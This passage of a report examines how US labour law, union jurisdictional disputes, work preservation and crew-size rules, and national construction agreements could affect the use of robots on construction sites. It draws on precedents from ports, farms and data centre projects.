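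Newer cases have been no quicker. *NLRB Resolves Unions' Jurisdictional Dispute At Boston Hotel* (Brill, 2024) describes a dispute over who would install shower door enclosures at a Boston project. The docket for *North Atlantic States Regional Council of Carpenters (SAMAP USA, Corp.)* (NLRB, 2023) records a charge in February 2023 and a decision in March 2024, which awarded the work to the Carpenters (NLRB, 2024). A dispute over a machine that nobody has classified before is unlikely to take less time.

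### Local 18's campaign for forklifts and skid steers

A union that loses before the Board may keep pressing its claim. Around 2012, Operating Engineers Local 18 set out to regain forklift and skid steer (small loader) work from the Laborers in Ohio and Kentucky. Both unions had contracts that supported their claims, but laborers had done most of the disputed work for many years. Local 18 admitted that it "gave away" the right to all the work long ago. One of its opponents was Laborers' Local 310, which it had also faced over the modified forklift in 1970.

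Operating Engineers Local 18 threatened strikes, picketed and filed pay-in-lieu grievances, which demand that an employer pay a union's members for work others did. The Associated General Contractors of America reports that the National Labor Relations Board ruled for the Laborers in several hearings, based on employer preference, past and industry practice, and efficiency. One of these cases, *International Union of Operating Engineers Local 18 and Its Branches*, ran from October 2012 to May 2014. Local 18 refused to comply and kept filing grievances until a federal appeals court upheld the Board in October 2017.

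Pay-in-lieu grievances can be expensive even if no work stops. If a robot runs for 1,500 hours and the claiming union's rate, including benefits, is $80 an hour, a successful grievance would cost the contractor $120,000 on top of what it had already paid the person who ran the robot. But once the Board has awarded the work to another union, the claiming union cannot lawfully keep pursuing such a grievance.

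The court rejected Local 18's argument that it was only preserving its members' work, which the law lets a union defend even with strikes and threats. Local 18's members had sometimes done similar work, including for one of the five companies in the case, but never to the exclusion of other unions, so the union was trying to acquire more. By this reasoning, carpenters who have always marked out a contractor's walls would have a good argument that they are preserving their work when a robot takes over the marking, while operating engineers who claimed the robot because it has motors would have a much weaker one.

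### The building trades' own Plan

The unions and several employer associations have their own, faster procedure, the *Plan for the Settlement of Jurisdictional Disputes in the Construction Industry* (Building and Construction Trades Department, AFL-CIO, 2011), which covers the United States and Canada. The Department is the umbrella body for the building trades unions, and the Plan binds its members automatically. An employer joins by signing a form, through a union contract that includes the Plan, or through an association with authority to bind the employer.

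Under the Plan, the contractor responsible for the work assigns it to a union and keeps that assignment. Other unions must stay at work while they challenge it, and the contractor may not hold up the job either. Only a national union or the employer's side can file the challenge, so a local union has to persuade its national union first.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Plan's administrator notifies the national unions and employers | 2 days |
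| If they can't settle, any of them may request arbitration | 5 days |
| Each party strikes one name from a list of arbitrators and ranks the rest | 3 days |
| The arbitrator holds a hearing | 7 days |
| The arbitrator decides after the case closes | 3 days |

Time limits shorter than seven days exclude weekends and holidays. If everyone uses all the time allowed and the hearing takes a day, the process lasts about three and a half weeks, compared with six months for Nickelson's forklifts.

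The arbitrator must apply the criteria in order. If an agreement between the two unions covers the work, it settles the case. Otherwise, the arbitrator considers established practice in the industry and prevailing practice in the locality. Earlier rulings that the trades treat as precedents, called decisions of record, get equal weight unless local practice over the past ten years favours one craft. Local practice then takes precedence, provided the craft didn't establish it improperly, for instance by undercutting wages. The arbitrator may consider efficiency, cost, good management and the employer's past practices only if none of these criteria settles the case.

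The Plan's criteria don't include the employer's current preference, which the Board weighs heavily. A contractor that joins the Plan gives up some control over who runs its robot in return for a quick decision and a promise that nobody will strike.

If a union stops work anyway and all the parties are bound by the Plan, an even faster procedure applies. The administrator picks an arbitrator, who holds a hearing within 24 hours of being chosen and rules within three hours of its close. The arbitrator decides only whether a stoppage or other violation has occurred, so the union can't defend itself by proving that it deserved the work. The arbitrator can order the union back to work but can't award damages. The Plan also treats some filings as obstruction, including grievances over a bound contractor's work assignment. Local 18's many pay-in-lieu grievances would have violated the Plan if everyone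 involved had been bound by it.

### When the two procedures disagree

The Board does not decide a dispute if all the parties, including the employer, are bound to another way of settling it. In 2010, it effectively dismissed a case involving a regional carpenters' council in the Pacific Northwest after finding that all the parties were bound to the Plan (AGC, 2010). If the employer isn't bound, the Board and the Plan can reach opposite decisions, as they have over a new building method.

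In the mid-1950s, the industry developed a new way of applying tile. Two Houston contractors had their tile setters also spread the mortar underneath, but the Plasterers' union claimed the mortar work. The trades' Joint Board, which handled such cases before the present Plan, gave most of the work at one contractor to the plasterers, based on an agreement the two national unions had signed in 1917. The contractor, which had never agreed to be bound, refused to change its crew, and the Plasterers picketed. The National Labor Relations Board then gave the work to the tile setters, citing their contract, the employers' past practice and the quality and cost of their work.

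In *National Labor Relations Board v. Plasterers' Local Union No. 79* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the employers were parties to the dispute, so a settlement procedure that bound only the unions couldn't displace the Board. The employers said that without the mortar work their costs would rise substantially and, because they had no contract with the Plasterers, they would lose 30 to 40 percent of their business.

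The Court also explained that a section 10(k) award is not binding by itself. If the losing union keeps picketing, the Board can pursue the original charge and order the union to stop. If the picketing union wins the award and the employer ignores it, the employer's charge fails and the picketing can continue.

### A layout robot with no past practice

No published Board decision seems to deal with a layout robot or a remote-controlled demolition machine. Few such robots are on union sites yet, and contractors may be settling claims at the pre-job meetings where they announce work assignments. The older cases give a fair idea of how each procedure would apply to such a robot.

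Suppose a general contractor has contracts with both the Carpenters and the Operating Engineers. It buys a robot that marks where walls will go on concrete floors and gives it to a carpenter. The Operating Engineers claim the work of operating the robot because it is powered equipment, and they threaten to picket.

The outcome depends heavily on how the Board describes the work. In the Nickelson case, Local 150 wanted the Board to call the job "renovation" or "restoration" instead of demolition, which might have weakened the Laborers' claim. Here the carpenters would say the work is marking out walls, which they have done for the contractor with chalk for years, while the operating engineers would say it is running a machine. Past practice and area practice would both favour the carpenters if the Board accepted their description, but there would be no practice to consider if it accepted the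 engineers'.

The carpenter would probably keep the robot in either case. The contractor prefers carpenters, and that preference counts for more when there is no past practice. Efficiency also favors the carpenter, who can correct a bad line and frame walls while the robot marks the next room. A specialist operator might have nothing else to do. The skill factor depends on which union trained its members first, and a short course may be enough. In the NLRB's *Caretti, Inc* (1998), a dispute over a crane, the laborer who ran it had received one day of formal training and one day of practice in the employer's yard.

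The result under the Plan is harder to predict. An arbitrator would first look for an agreement between the two national unions. An old agreement could decide the case even if the unions never imagined a robot when they signed it, as the 1917 agreement did for the Houston mortar. The Plan's rulebook contains 138 pages of agreements and decisions of record. New York's local collection, NYC Building Trades' *Carpentry*, includes a 1928 ruling that gives carpenters the building of certain scaffolds but gives bricklayers' laborers the planks that bricklayers will use.

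If no agreement or earlier ruling fits, the arbitrator looks at existing practice. If the arbitrator treats the robot as a new way of doing old work, practice would favour the carpenters for wall lines but could give plumbers the pipe marks and electricians the conduit marks. The contractor might then need three people to take turns with one machine, which would remove much of the saving. If the arbitrator treats it as entirely new work, there would be no practice to follow, and the arbitrator could then consider efficiency, which favours a single operator. Contractors bound to the Plan therefore have good reason to ask the national unions for an agreement on layout robots before the first dispute.

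Both procedures normally decide only the job in question, though the Board can make a broader award if it expects the dispute to recur. But the first few jobs establish the local practice that later arbitrators and Board members will consider, so a union might reasonably fight hard over one small robot because it expects hundreds more.

### Robots that arrive with their own operators

Some robot companies rent out a machine together with a technician. The nearest precedent comes from the docks at Astoria, Oregon, where two stevedoring companies leased floating cranes to load logs onto ships. The cranes came with crews from the Operating Engineers union, who had run them there since 1964. In April 1969, longshoremen refused to hook up the logs. The companies dismissed the crane crews, leased the cranes without operators and gave the work to longshoremen.

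The National Labor Relations Board sided with the operating engineers, who were more skilled and had a better safety record, even though the employers now preferred longshoremen. The Ninth Circuit refused to enforce that decision in *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union* (1974). The stevedoring companies had never had a contract with the Operating Engineers, but their contract with the longshoremen let employers bring in labour-saving machines while preserving the longshoremen's right to the jobs. An arbitrator had ruled that this contract covered the cranes. The crane owners had made the earlier assignment, so it didn't show whom the stevedoring companies preferred.

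A contractor that rents a drilling robot with the vendor's technician could use the same argument if it later rents only the robot and has its own workers operate it. The technician's earlier work would count as the vendor's practice. The Ninth Circuit also noted that the companies had promised to train longshoremen on new machines, so the longshoremen's initial lack of skill was a weak reason to deny them the work. A contractor could make a similar promise to one of its unions before the robot arrives. The precedent is limited because it depended heavily on an unusual contract and an arbitrator's reading of it.

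### From choosing an operator to needing one

A contractor may avoid a dispute by paying for an extra person. On a site with 200 workers, a two-day shutdown wastes 3,200 hours of labour at eight hours a day. A second full-time operator would take more than a year and a half to work that many hours. It can therefore be sensible to assign both a carpenter and an operating engineer to one robot, even if the contractor would probably win before the Board. Neither procedure requires the second operator, and with one the robot would save less labour than its maker promised.

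Unions are also preparing their members to run robots. Dusty Robotics' *Carpenters Union Launches Dusty Training Course* describes a layout course with the carpenters' union in Northern California. The company had trained hundreds of operators and said it would need more than a hundred times as many. Built Robotics, which makes autonomous earthmoving equipment, set up a training partnership with the Operating Engineers, according to The Robot Report's *Built Robotics Partners with International Union of Operating Engineers for Training*. These programs help the companies find operators and help each union argue that its members have the right skills.

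Attitudes depend on what the machine replaces. Fortune (2019) reported that some masons feared for their jobs when Construction Robotics showed its bricklaying robot SAM at a trade show in 2015. The bricklayers' union was more receptive to the company's MULE, an arm that lifts heavy materials while the mason places them.

Tolson, a New Jersey union official, told NJBIZ that his union had already moved from hand trowels to walk-behind and then ride-on machines, and that the new machines "still need humans to operate them". That is true of a layout robot with a carpenter beside it, but an autonomous excavator may need nobody on site. If the Operating Engineers demanded that one of their members sit in the cab and no other group claimed the work, there would be no jurisdictional dispute for the Board to settle under section 10(k). The union would have to rely on its contract with the contractor.

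## Whether union agreements can keep robots off a site

US labor law lets a union ask a contractor to discuss a new machine, set a minimum crew, retrain workers and even promise not to use the machine. But two national agreements for industrial work leave nearly all of these decisions to the contractor.

### Bargaining over a robot and its effects

An employer with a unionised workforce must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, says in *Is That Robot in the Bargaining Unit?* that an employer can generally make a basic change to its business without bargaining, but may have to bargain over a change only in how the work gets done or who does it. A drywall firm that buys a finishing robot is still in the same business, so it should assume that it has to bargain unless its contract already settles the question.

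When a contractor bargains with a union, it must explain its plans, answer reasonable requests for information and negotiate, but it doesn't have to agree. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the contractor can generally put its last offer into effect, and the union can strike if no contract forbids it. If the contractor skips the talks, the National Labor Relations Board can order it to restore the old arrangement and pay the workers their lost wages.

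Even a contractor that can decide to use a robot without the union's consent usually has to bargain over the effects on its workers. The union can make demands about retraining, the robot operator's pay and the order of layoffs. These demands can make the robot more expensive, but they don't keep it off the site.

The duty to bargain is clearest when a robot company brings its own crew. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before it replaced its maintenance workers with workers from an outside firm. A contractor that dismissed its drillers and paid a robot company to drill the same holes would be doing much the same thing.

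Unlike a manufacturer, a construction contractor often signs a union agreement before hiring anyone. When the agreement expires, the contractor generally doesn't have to negotiate a new one, so a union that wants limits on robots has to get them into the agreement at the start. If the agreement lets the contractor choose its tools, the union has usually given up the right to bargain over that choice until the agreement expires. The union can still hand out leaflets, hang banners and send long requests for information, as Jackson Lewis warns, but none of these can force the contractor to give up the robot.

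### Crew-size rules

A crew-size rule sets the fewest workers an employer must assign to a task or a machine. Federal law bars unions from making employers pay for work that nobody does, but the ban is narrow. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed newspaper printers to collect pay for setting duplicate advertisements that the paper then threw away, because they had done the work. A union can therefore demand a second operator for a robot, as long as that operator has work to do.

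The cost of a crew-size rule depends on how many workers the robot replaces. Suppose the agreement requires two people with every robot. A robot that does the work of ten still saves the contractor eight wages, but one that does the work of three saves only one, which may not pay for the machine. Crew-size rules therefore most discourage the use of small robots that replace few workers, such as those that mark floors or drill ceilings.

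Union agreements can also prevent one person from running several machines. Suppose a contractor has five robots that each work 1,500 hours a year, and an operator costs $80 an hour. The contractor would pay $600,000 a year for operators under a rule of one operator per robot, but $120,000 if one person could run all five at once.

### The carpenters who refused 3,600 doors

A work preservation clause protects work that the employer's own workers have traditionally done. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1967). Frouge, a general contractor, was building housing in Philadelphia and needed 3,600 doors. Carpenters there normally worked on blank doors on site, cutting the openings for the knobs and hinges and bevelling the edges to fit the frames. Frouge instead ordered doors on which a factory had already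 done this work. Its agreement with the carpenters included a rule that they would not handle such doors, and the union told its members not to hang them. Frouge withdrew the doors and used blank ones.

The door makers' association complained that this was an illegal boycott. Federal law forbids secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one employer to affect another, and since 1959 it has also forbidden most agreements made for that purpose. The Court ruled for the carpenters by five votes to four. It reasoned that the carpenters' rule dealt with Frouge's relations with its own workers, that they were protecting their existing jobs rather than trying to gain new ones, and that the harm to the factory was incidental.

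The carpenters' conduct supported this view. They refused factory-fitted doors even if union members had made them, so they objected to losing the fitting work, regardless of who did it instead. The same rule required doors and other woodwork to carry the carpenters' union label. That requirement did depend on who had made the goods, and the Board found it unlawful.

The four dissenters thought the statute's plain words covered the carpenters' boycott, because it forced a contractor to stop using another company's product. The door makers and their supporters gave economic and technological reasons for banning such clauses, but the majority said they should take those arguments to Congress. Justice Harlan, who supplied one of the five votes, stressed that the union's only aim was to protect its members from losing work to new technology.

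By the same reasoning, drywall finishers who have always sanded a contractor's joints could lawfully negotiate a clause that bars a sanding robot. A clause that barred only robots from non-union manufacturers would probably be unlawful, because it would target the manufacturer. A union trying to gain work can't rely on this protection, as Local 18 found when it claimed the forklifts.

### When the owner chooses the robot

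Frouge could have ordered blank doors from the start, because its contract with the owner didn't call for fitted ones. Three other contractors in the dispute had contracts with the owners that required doors to come cut and finished. The carpenters refused to hang those doors too, and the Board held that refusal unlawful. These contractors had no power to give the union what it wanted, so the pressure was really on the owners to change their specifications.

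The Board defended the same distinction before the U.S. Supreme Court in 1976. The job specifications required heating and cooling units with factory-fitted pipes, and steamfitters had refused to install the units. The Board's lawyer argued that a refusal is unlawful if even one of its aims is secondary. The Court upheld the Board in 1977.

An owner, such as a technology company, might use this distinction to get a drilling robot onto its site by writing the robot into the specifications before subcontractors bid. The winning subcontractor would then have no power to leave the robot out, and a union that pressured the subcontractor would risk an unlawful secondary boycott. This argument is weaker for robots than for doors. Normally the owner decides what goes into the building but the contractor decides how to install it, and workers have a better claim to bargain with their employer over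 its tools.

Congress exempted work on construction sites from the 1959 ban, so general contractors may still promise to hire only union subcontractors. A robot company that sends a crew to the site may therefore have to sign a union agreement. The exemption doesn't cover a factory that makes wall panels off-site.

### What the national agreements say about machines

The umbrella body behind the Plan for settling disputes between unions is now called North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU). Contractors can use NABTU's *National Construction Agreement* (2019) on approved industrial projects. It works as a project labor agreement, a collective agreement made before hiring that sets labor terms for every contractor on one project. NMAPC's *National Maintenance Agreement* (2012), administered by a joint committee of unions and contractors, mainly covers maintenance and renovation of industrial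 plants. On the jobs they cover, both agreements override local ones, so a local crew-size rule would not normally apply.

| | NABTU's construction agreement | NMAPC's maintenance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools | Employer may use "labor saving devices" | Employer decides the methods and amount of equipment |
| Crew size | Employer decides; no standby crews | Employer decides, but must have enough people to work safely |
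| Machines per worker | Employer decides | No separate rule |
| Strikes during the agreement | Banned | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| New construction | Covered | Excluded in the standard text |

Neither agreement mentions robots, but both protect new tools far more than they restrict them. The construction agreement bans "restrictions on the full use of tools or equipment". Its most valuable clause for a robot user lets the employer decide how many pieces of equipment one employee operates, which gives the contractor control over how many robots each worker supervises. The unions probably had pumps and welding machines in mind, but the wording does not limit the clause to simple equipment.

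The unions' best argument under either agreement would be safety. The construction agreement allows limits on the use of labor where safety regulations require them, and the maintenance agreement ties crew size to safe work. A union could file a grievance arguing that one person can't safely watch five robots on a crowded floor. That argument would be weaker under the construction agreement, since no federal regulation sets a maximum number of robots per person.

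The strike bans carry penalties. If an arbitrator finds an illegal stoppage under the construction agreement, the union owes $10,000 for the first shift, $15,000 for the second, $20,000 for the third and $25,000 for each one after that. A ten-shift stoppage would cost it $220,000. That is little compared with the cost of delaying a large project, but the arbitrator can also order the strikers back to work, and a court can enforce the order.

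A shortage of workers weakens the unions' control further. Under both agreements, if the local union can't supply workers within 48 hours, not counting weekends and holidays, the employer may hire from any source. In a boom, a contractor could well hire a non-union technician to run its robot on a union project, although the agreements' union-membership rules would still apply where state law permits them.

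A contractor can rent a robot from a non-union company, because supplying equipment doesn't count as subcontracting under the construction agreement. But if the company's own crew also drills the holes, the company is probably a subcontractor and has to sign the agreement. Another clause lets outside specialists install or service unusual equipment. A contractor might rely on it to have the robot company repair the robot, but the clause is unlikely to let the company do a trade's work.

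The construction agreement's signature pages have no line for the operating engineers or the carpenters, both of whom are likely to claim robot work. A contractor would have to check its separate contracts with those unions before relying on these clauses. The agreement also leaves some specialist work, including elevators, to other national agreements. Restrictions on machines are more likely in local agreements, like the Philadelphia one that covered the doors.

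Employers on these projects also pay into a joint fund with the unions. The main contractor contributes between $12,500 and $125,000, depending on the project's size. One of the fund's purposes is to develop and introduce new technology, so the money could pay for robot training.

### Union members who run robots

The operating engineers' training partnership with Built Robotics began in 2020, and in February 2023 the company announced its renewal through 2026 (Built Robotics, 2023). Heavy Equipment Guide's *Built Robotics and the IUOE renew robotic equipment operator training partnership* reports that the company agreed to pay the union's national training fund $1 for every hour a robot works. If an operator costs $80 an hour, the payment is little more than 1 percent of that cost. This is a cheap way for a robot company to get the union's cooperation, but it would hardly compensate operators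 if the robots replaced them.

The partnership is due to end this month, and neither side appears to have announced an extension. The company is still expanding, and has signed a three-year agreement to supply dozens of robots for solar projects, according to Construction Equipment's *Blattner Deploys Robots on Solar Projects* (2025). The robots will drive piles, survey, drill, dig trenches and move materials, and people will operate them from a safe distance. If 50 robots each worked 1,500 hours a year, the $1-an-hour payment would come to $75,000 a year.

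Raise Robotics wanted to automate the marking and fixing of brackets for glass façades, a repetitive job at height. In San Francisco, it worked with the painters' union, which also represents glaziers. It developed a two-day class and trained union members to run its robot. Members of the union's District Council 16 then used the robot to mark out the façade of a new operations centre for the city's public utilities commission, according to *What AI Gets Wrong*, an article in *Organized Labor*, a San Francisco building trades newspaper.

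Conley Oster, a founder of Raise, told the newspaper why the company had sought the union's support: "If unions don’t want us there, we won’t be working on big projects." The union also benefited because its members ran the machine. They told the company to make the robot easy to use, and Oster concluded that it should also be easy to diagnose and repair.

Other union members in the city were more sceptical. Robert Collins, a foreman who belongs to the sign and display workers' union, said robots can't yet put up booths and signs to the standard customers want. He added that members record which workers are good at which tasks, and who works well together, in spreadsheets they don't share. That could make his trade harder to automate, although he said no AI company had ever asked for the data.

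Collins's objections stop short of a refusal to work with robots. The Philadelphia carpenters refused to handle a product, not to work beside a machine. Unions outside construction have gone further. Jackson Lewis mentions hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas who reportedly threatened to strike over automation, and package delivery workers who negotiated contract protections against drones and self-driving vehicles. Dockworkers have also won limits on automation.

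### OpenAI, Meta and the Michigan data centre

In March 2026 OpenAI and the building trades unions announced a partnership on apprenticeships, labor standards, safety and public policy. NABTU (2026) said OpenAI would also support a nonprofit that prepares people for union apprenticeships. NABTU's announcement doesn't mention robots.

The first project under the partnership is a data centre campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan, part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. NABTU expects more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices to work there (*North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*, 2026). Oracle (2026) reports that by June more than 700 were on site and had worked over 300,000 hours. It describes the deal, which covers 14 unions, as a project labor agreement under the National Maintenance Agreement.

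The choice of agreement is odd, because the 2012 text excludes new construction and the campus is new. The text lets the participating unions approve an addendum for a particular project, so they may have used one here, or changed the standard wording since 2012. Walbridge, the general contractor, says its early work with the developer was central to the agreement's design. These companies' announcements don't give the terms on crew size or equipment, or mention robots.

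If the Michigan deal keeps the standard clauses, Walbridge can choose its equipment and crew sizes, and the unions can't strike over either. An addendum could change that, so a company that wants robots on a similar campus should read the addendum before relying on the standard agreement.

Meta signed its own memorandum with the building trades in August. The Washington Examiner's admiring column *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (2026) reports that local unions will adapt their training to data centre work, including high-voltage power and cooling, and that Meta will treat them as long-term partners. The column reports no terms on robots either. A general promise to use union labor doesn't stop a contractor from giving its union workers better machines. But it could make using a robot with no operator awkward, because Meta has publicly tied its building programme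 to jobs for union members.

### How much of the work is union

Union members made up 11.1 percent of US construction employees in 2025, up from 10.3 percent in 2024 but down from 17.5 percent in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most contractors therefore have no union agreement that could restrict a robot. Labor Notes' *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers* links the 2025 rise to data centres and public works, and warns that new members may leave if the union jobs don't continue.

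The union share is higher on large commercial projects. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports an Associated General Contractors estimate that commercial construction is roughly one-third union and that data centres are probably similar. Google said union members do most of the work on its data centres. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said, based on its own survey, that it had members on more than 90 percent of US data centre projects.

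These figures can all be true. A project with union pipefitters counts towards the plumbers' 90 percent even if most of its workers, including the drywall crews, are non-union. For a robot, the union share of its trade matters more than the union share of the whole project. Bringing in a pipe-fitting robot will probably involve a union on almost any data centre, while bringing in a drywall robot may not.

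Data centres accounted for 2.3 percent of US construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Even if unions could keep robots off every data centre, contractors could still use them on most other sites.

### Union work rules and productivity

In a 1984 study of US construction, the economist Steven Allen found that union workers produced more per person than non-union workers, which would be unlikely if union work rules wasted a great deal of labor. Using 1972 census data, Allen estimated that value added per worker was 44 to 52 percent higher for union labor. Part of that gap reflected higher building prices in heavily unionised areas, and correcting for price differences reduced it to 17 to 22 percent.

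The study measures the combined effect of everything that differs between union and non-union work, so it can't show whether a particular rule was harmful. For example, better training and hiring halls that supply skilled workers quickly could raise output by more than crew-size rules lower it. The data are also more than 50 years old, but the study is still a good reason not to assume that a union site will be slow.

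The study also provides little evidence about robots that replace most of a crew. When the machine does the work, higher productivity from training matters less and a rule that requires an attendant matters more. But higher union wages give a contractor more reason to buy a robot, unless the union limits it. A robot that saves 1,000 hours is worth $80,000 to a contractor that pays $80 an hour but only $50,000 to one that pays $50.

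### Would unions use a boom to block robots?

Unions have little reason to fight machines while they can't fill the jobs they already have. NABTU reported record numbers of members and apprentices in 2025. Levy reports that a boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania put together a class of more than 200 apprentices after recruiting none for four years, and still needed more. In central Ohio, data centres account for at least 40 percent of the hours that building trades members work. A robot that relieves a shortage there may help a crew finish one project sooner and move to the next, without any member losing a job.

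The same boom gives unions more bargaining power, because owners are in a hurry and need political help as well as labor. Union members speak in favor of data centres at council meetings and lobby against proposed bans, often where local residents oppose the projects. Bloomberg Law reports that the electricians' union has asked its members to lobby Congress against a moratorium. A technology company that depends on this support may not want a dispute over robots, even if its contract would let it win.

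Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that data centre projects would go ahead even if his members refused to work on them: "They’re not stopping because of organized labor." He was defending his union's alliance with technology companies, so he had a reason to play down the union's power. But his claim is plausible, at least outside the most unionised cities and trades, because most construction workers are not union members.

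Oster's remark that Raise needs the unions' consent is compatible with this. A union that can't stop construction of a multibillion-dollar campus may still be able to keep one startup's robot off it, because the general contractor can finish the building without the robot and would rather avoid a dispute. This power should shrink as robots become more useful, because a contractor that would easily give up a machine that saves two weeks will fight for one that saves six months.

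On balance, the evidence suggests that unions will cooperate for now. The national agreements give contractors wide freedom over tools, and the operating engineers' and painters' unions have both chosen to train members on robots. Unions will probably ask for paid training and a member at the controls before they try to ban a machine. Those terms would raise the cost of small robots most and limit the savings from having one person run many machines.

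The operating engineers and the painters agreed to robots that their members would run, so their cooperation has not yet been tested on machines that need no operator. An excavator that digs all night with nobody at the controls gives the union's members no machine to run, and they may object much more strongly if the boom ends and they are looking for work. Even then, they could not change the terms on every project at once. The National Construction Agreement renews each year unless one side gives notice, but a project already under way keeps its terms until it is finished.

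## How similar rules held up under economic pressure

The rules that restrict robots on construction sites have not yet faced enough economic pressure to show how quickly they would loosen. Similar disputes have occurred at ports, on farms, during a highway repair and at a car factory.

| Case | Rule or demand | Pressure on it | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast ports | Load limits and minimum crews | Employers wanted machines and would pay for them | 14 months from an interim deal to the 1960 agreement | Most limits ended, but some minimum crews stayed |
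| East Coast ports | No fully automated terminals | Employers wanted more automation | Five months from strike to signed contract | Ban stays until 2030, with more room for semi-automated cranes |
| California farms | An operator at the controls | Growers were short of workers and makers wanted to sell driverless tractors | Nearly eight years by August 2026 | Rule stays, except in fields without workers |
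| Interstate 95 | Competitive bidding and other state procedures | A major highway was closed | One day to suspend them, 12 to reopen the road | Suspended for this repair only |
| Hyundai | No new robots without the union's agreement | The company planned to use humanoids | Seven months from demand to deal | Pay, hiring and talks, but no veto |

These cases are well documented and each resembles a barrier on construction sites, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show how often such rules give way. The highway repair is famous because it was so fast, while a union that quietly dropped an objection to a machine would probably have left no record.

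### Ports on two coasts

Work rules on US West Coast docks once limited the load a crane could lift in one sling, set the size of each work gang and could require dockworkers to handle the same cargo twice. In October 1960, 14 months after an interim deal, the dockworkers' union gave up most of these rules in exchange for money. The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), signed by the employers' body, the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), let employers change their methods and use labor-saving devices. It also barred interpreting the contract to require "unnecessary men".

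The agreement still required a minimum crew. A basic gang for general cargo had at least a winch driver, a hatch tender, two sling men and four men in the ship's hold. Employers could bring machines and their drivers into the hold and send out the same number of men, but four hold men had to stay.

An employer introducing a new method of work had to discuss the crew with the union. If they couldn't agree, the employer could start with the crew it wanted while the contract's dispute procedure settled the matter. Work also had to continue during other disputes, unless there was a genuine danger to health or safety. A similar clause would help a contractor with a new robot, because a dispute over the crew could no longer keep the machine idle.

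In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed registered dockworkers a minimum weekly pay if machines reduced their hours, and paid for benefits such as early retirement. The guarantee did not cover hours lost to a fall in trade. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

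In 1963 the dockworkers' union demanded forklifts and faster mechanisation, complaining that employers were raising output by working people harder, according to Air Freight News. Trade was growing, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the pay guarantee cost little. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that the fund had $13 million left in 1966. The union paid a $1,200 bonus to each of the coast's 10,000 full-time dockworkers, and the next agreement dropped the guarantee.

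Support for the bargain weakened with time. Workers' Liberty, a socialist group critical of the union's leaders, reports that members approved the 1960 agreement by two to one and its 1966 successor by only seven to five. In 1971 they went on strike for a total of 134 days. Their demands included a guaranteed week's work or pay and a larger share of container-handling work. Buying out the old rules worked for about a decade but didn't permanently settle who would benefit from the machines.

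Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have kept much more control. Their previous contract prohibited fully automated terminals and allowed partial automation only with protections for workers (S&P Global, 2023). In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. They returned to work after employers agreed to raise pay by 62 percent over six years, which would take the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 (Fortune, 2025). The two sides gave themselves until January 15, 2025, to agree on automation.

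In November the union broke off talks over a proposal for semi-automated equipment. According to the Journal of Commerce (2024), the employers replied that the union was trying to restrict existing technology. The two sides reached a deal about a week before the deadline. A person familiar with the talks told Fortune that ports would get more freedom to modernise but would have to hire new workers when they did, and that full automation was ruled out. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2025) describes a framework for introducing semi-automated gantry cranes while protecting existing jobs.

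According to WSWS (2025), a socialist site that attacked the deal, union leader Dennis Daggett said both sides must agree to any new technology before a terminal uses it. If that is accurate, the union nearly has a veto. Lloyd's List (2025) reported that the employers had traded their automation demands for new language on technology. The employers had already agreed to the raise in October, so they probably had little left to offer in exchange for automation in January.

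The United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) represents East Coast employers. Its *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) with the union keeps the terms of the 2018 contract in force until September 30, 2030, except where the new deal changes them. Nearly 99 percent of the union members who voted approved it (Schuler, *Done Deal*, 2025).

The West Coast dockworkers' union may not interfere with employers' right to use labor-saving devices, according to a fact sheet from PMA (2025). The contract also acknowledges that robotic terminals displace dockworkers. A 2023 deal set the number of mechanics at automated terminals, but the union was less successful in offsetting its earlier concessions on automation, S&P Global reported. People who aren't bound by the contract can still delay automation. PMA (2019) had to defend automation at a Los Angeles terminal during an appeal over a port permit, although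 it said the union contract allowed it.

Ports resemble unionised construction in their crew-size rules, their hiring halls and the damage a short strike can do. The large difference is that one contract covers every major port on a coast, so a shipping line can't easily avoid the union, and the employers can pay into one fund for a known list of workers. In construction, a union usually can't keep a machine off every site in its region, and no single employers' body can buy acceptance for it on all of them.

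The owner of a very large project could make a similar offer. The 1960 fund was worth about $2,900 per full-time dockworker, or roughly $30,000 in today's money. Paying $30,000 each to 2,500 tradespeople, about as many as the building trades expect on the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Michigan, would cost $75 million, less than 1 percent of a $10 billion project. The workers might still refuse, because a one-off payment is worth less to someone who expects robots on every later job.

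### California's driverless tractor rule

California's rule for farm machines is the closest legal match to a rule requiring a driver in every excavator. Section 3441(b) of its safety code requires self-propelled equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", as quoted in Automated Warehouse's *Monarch Tractor denied autonomous permit by Cal/OSHA*. The operator may leave the normal driving position only under conditions that include staying within 10 feet of the controls, seeing the machine's path and keeping its speed to 2 miles per hour or less (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

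Agri-Pulse reports that the rule dates from the 1970s and was meant to prevent deaths and injuries from rollovers and from drivers jumping off moving machines. A tractor with no driver removes both risks to the driver, but it can still injure other people in the field.

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) asked California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow autonomous machines. The board, whose seven members the governor appoints, refused in 2019. Cal/OSHA, the state agency that enforces the rules, had found too little research on whether the machines were safe.

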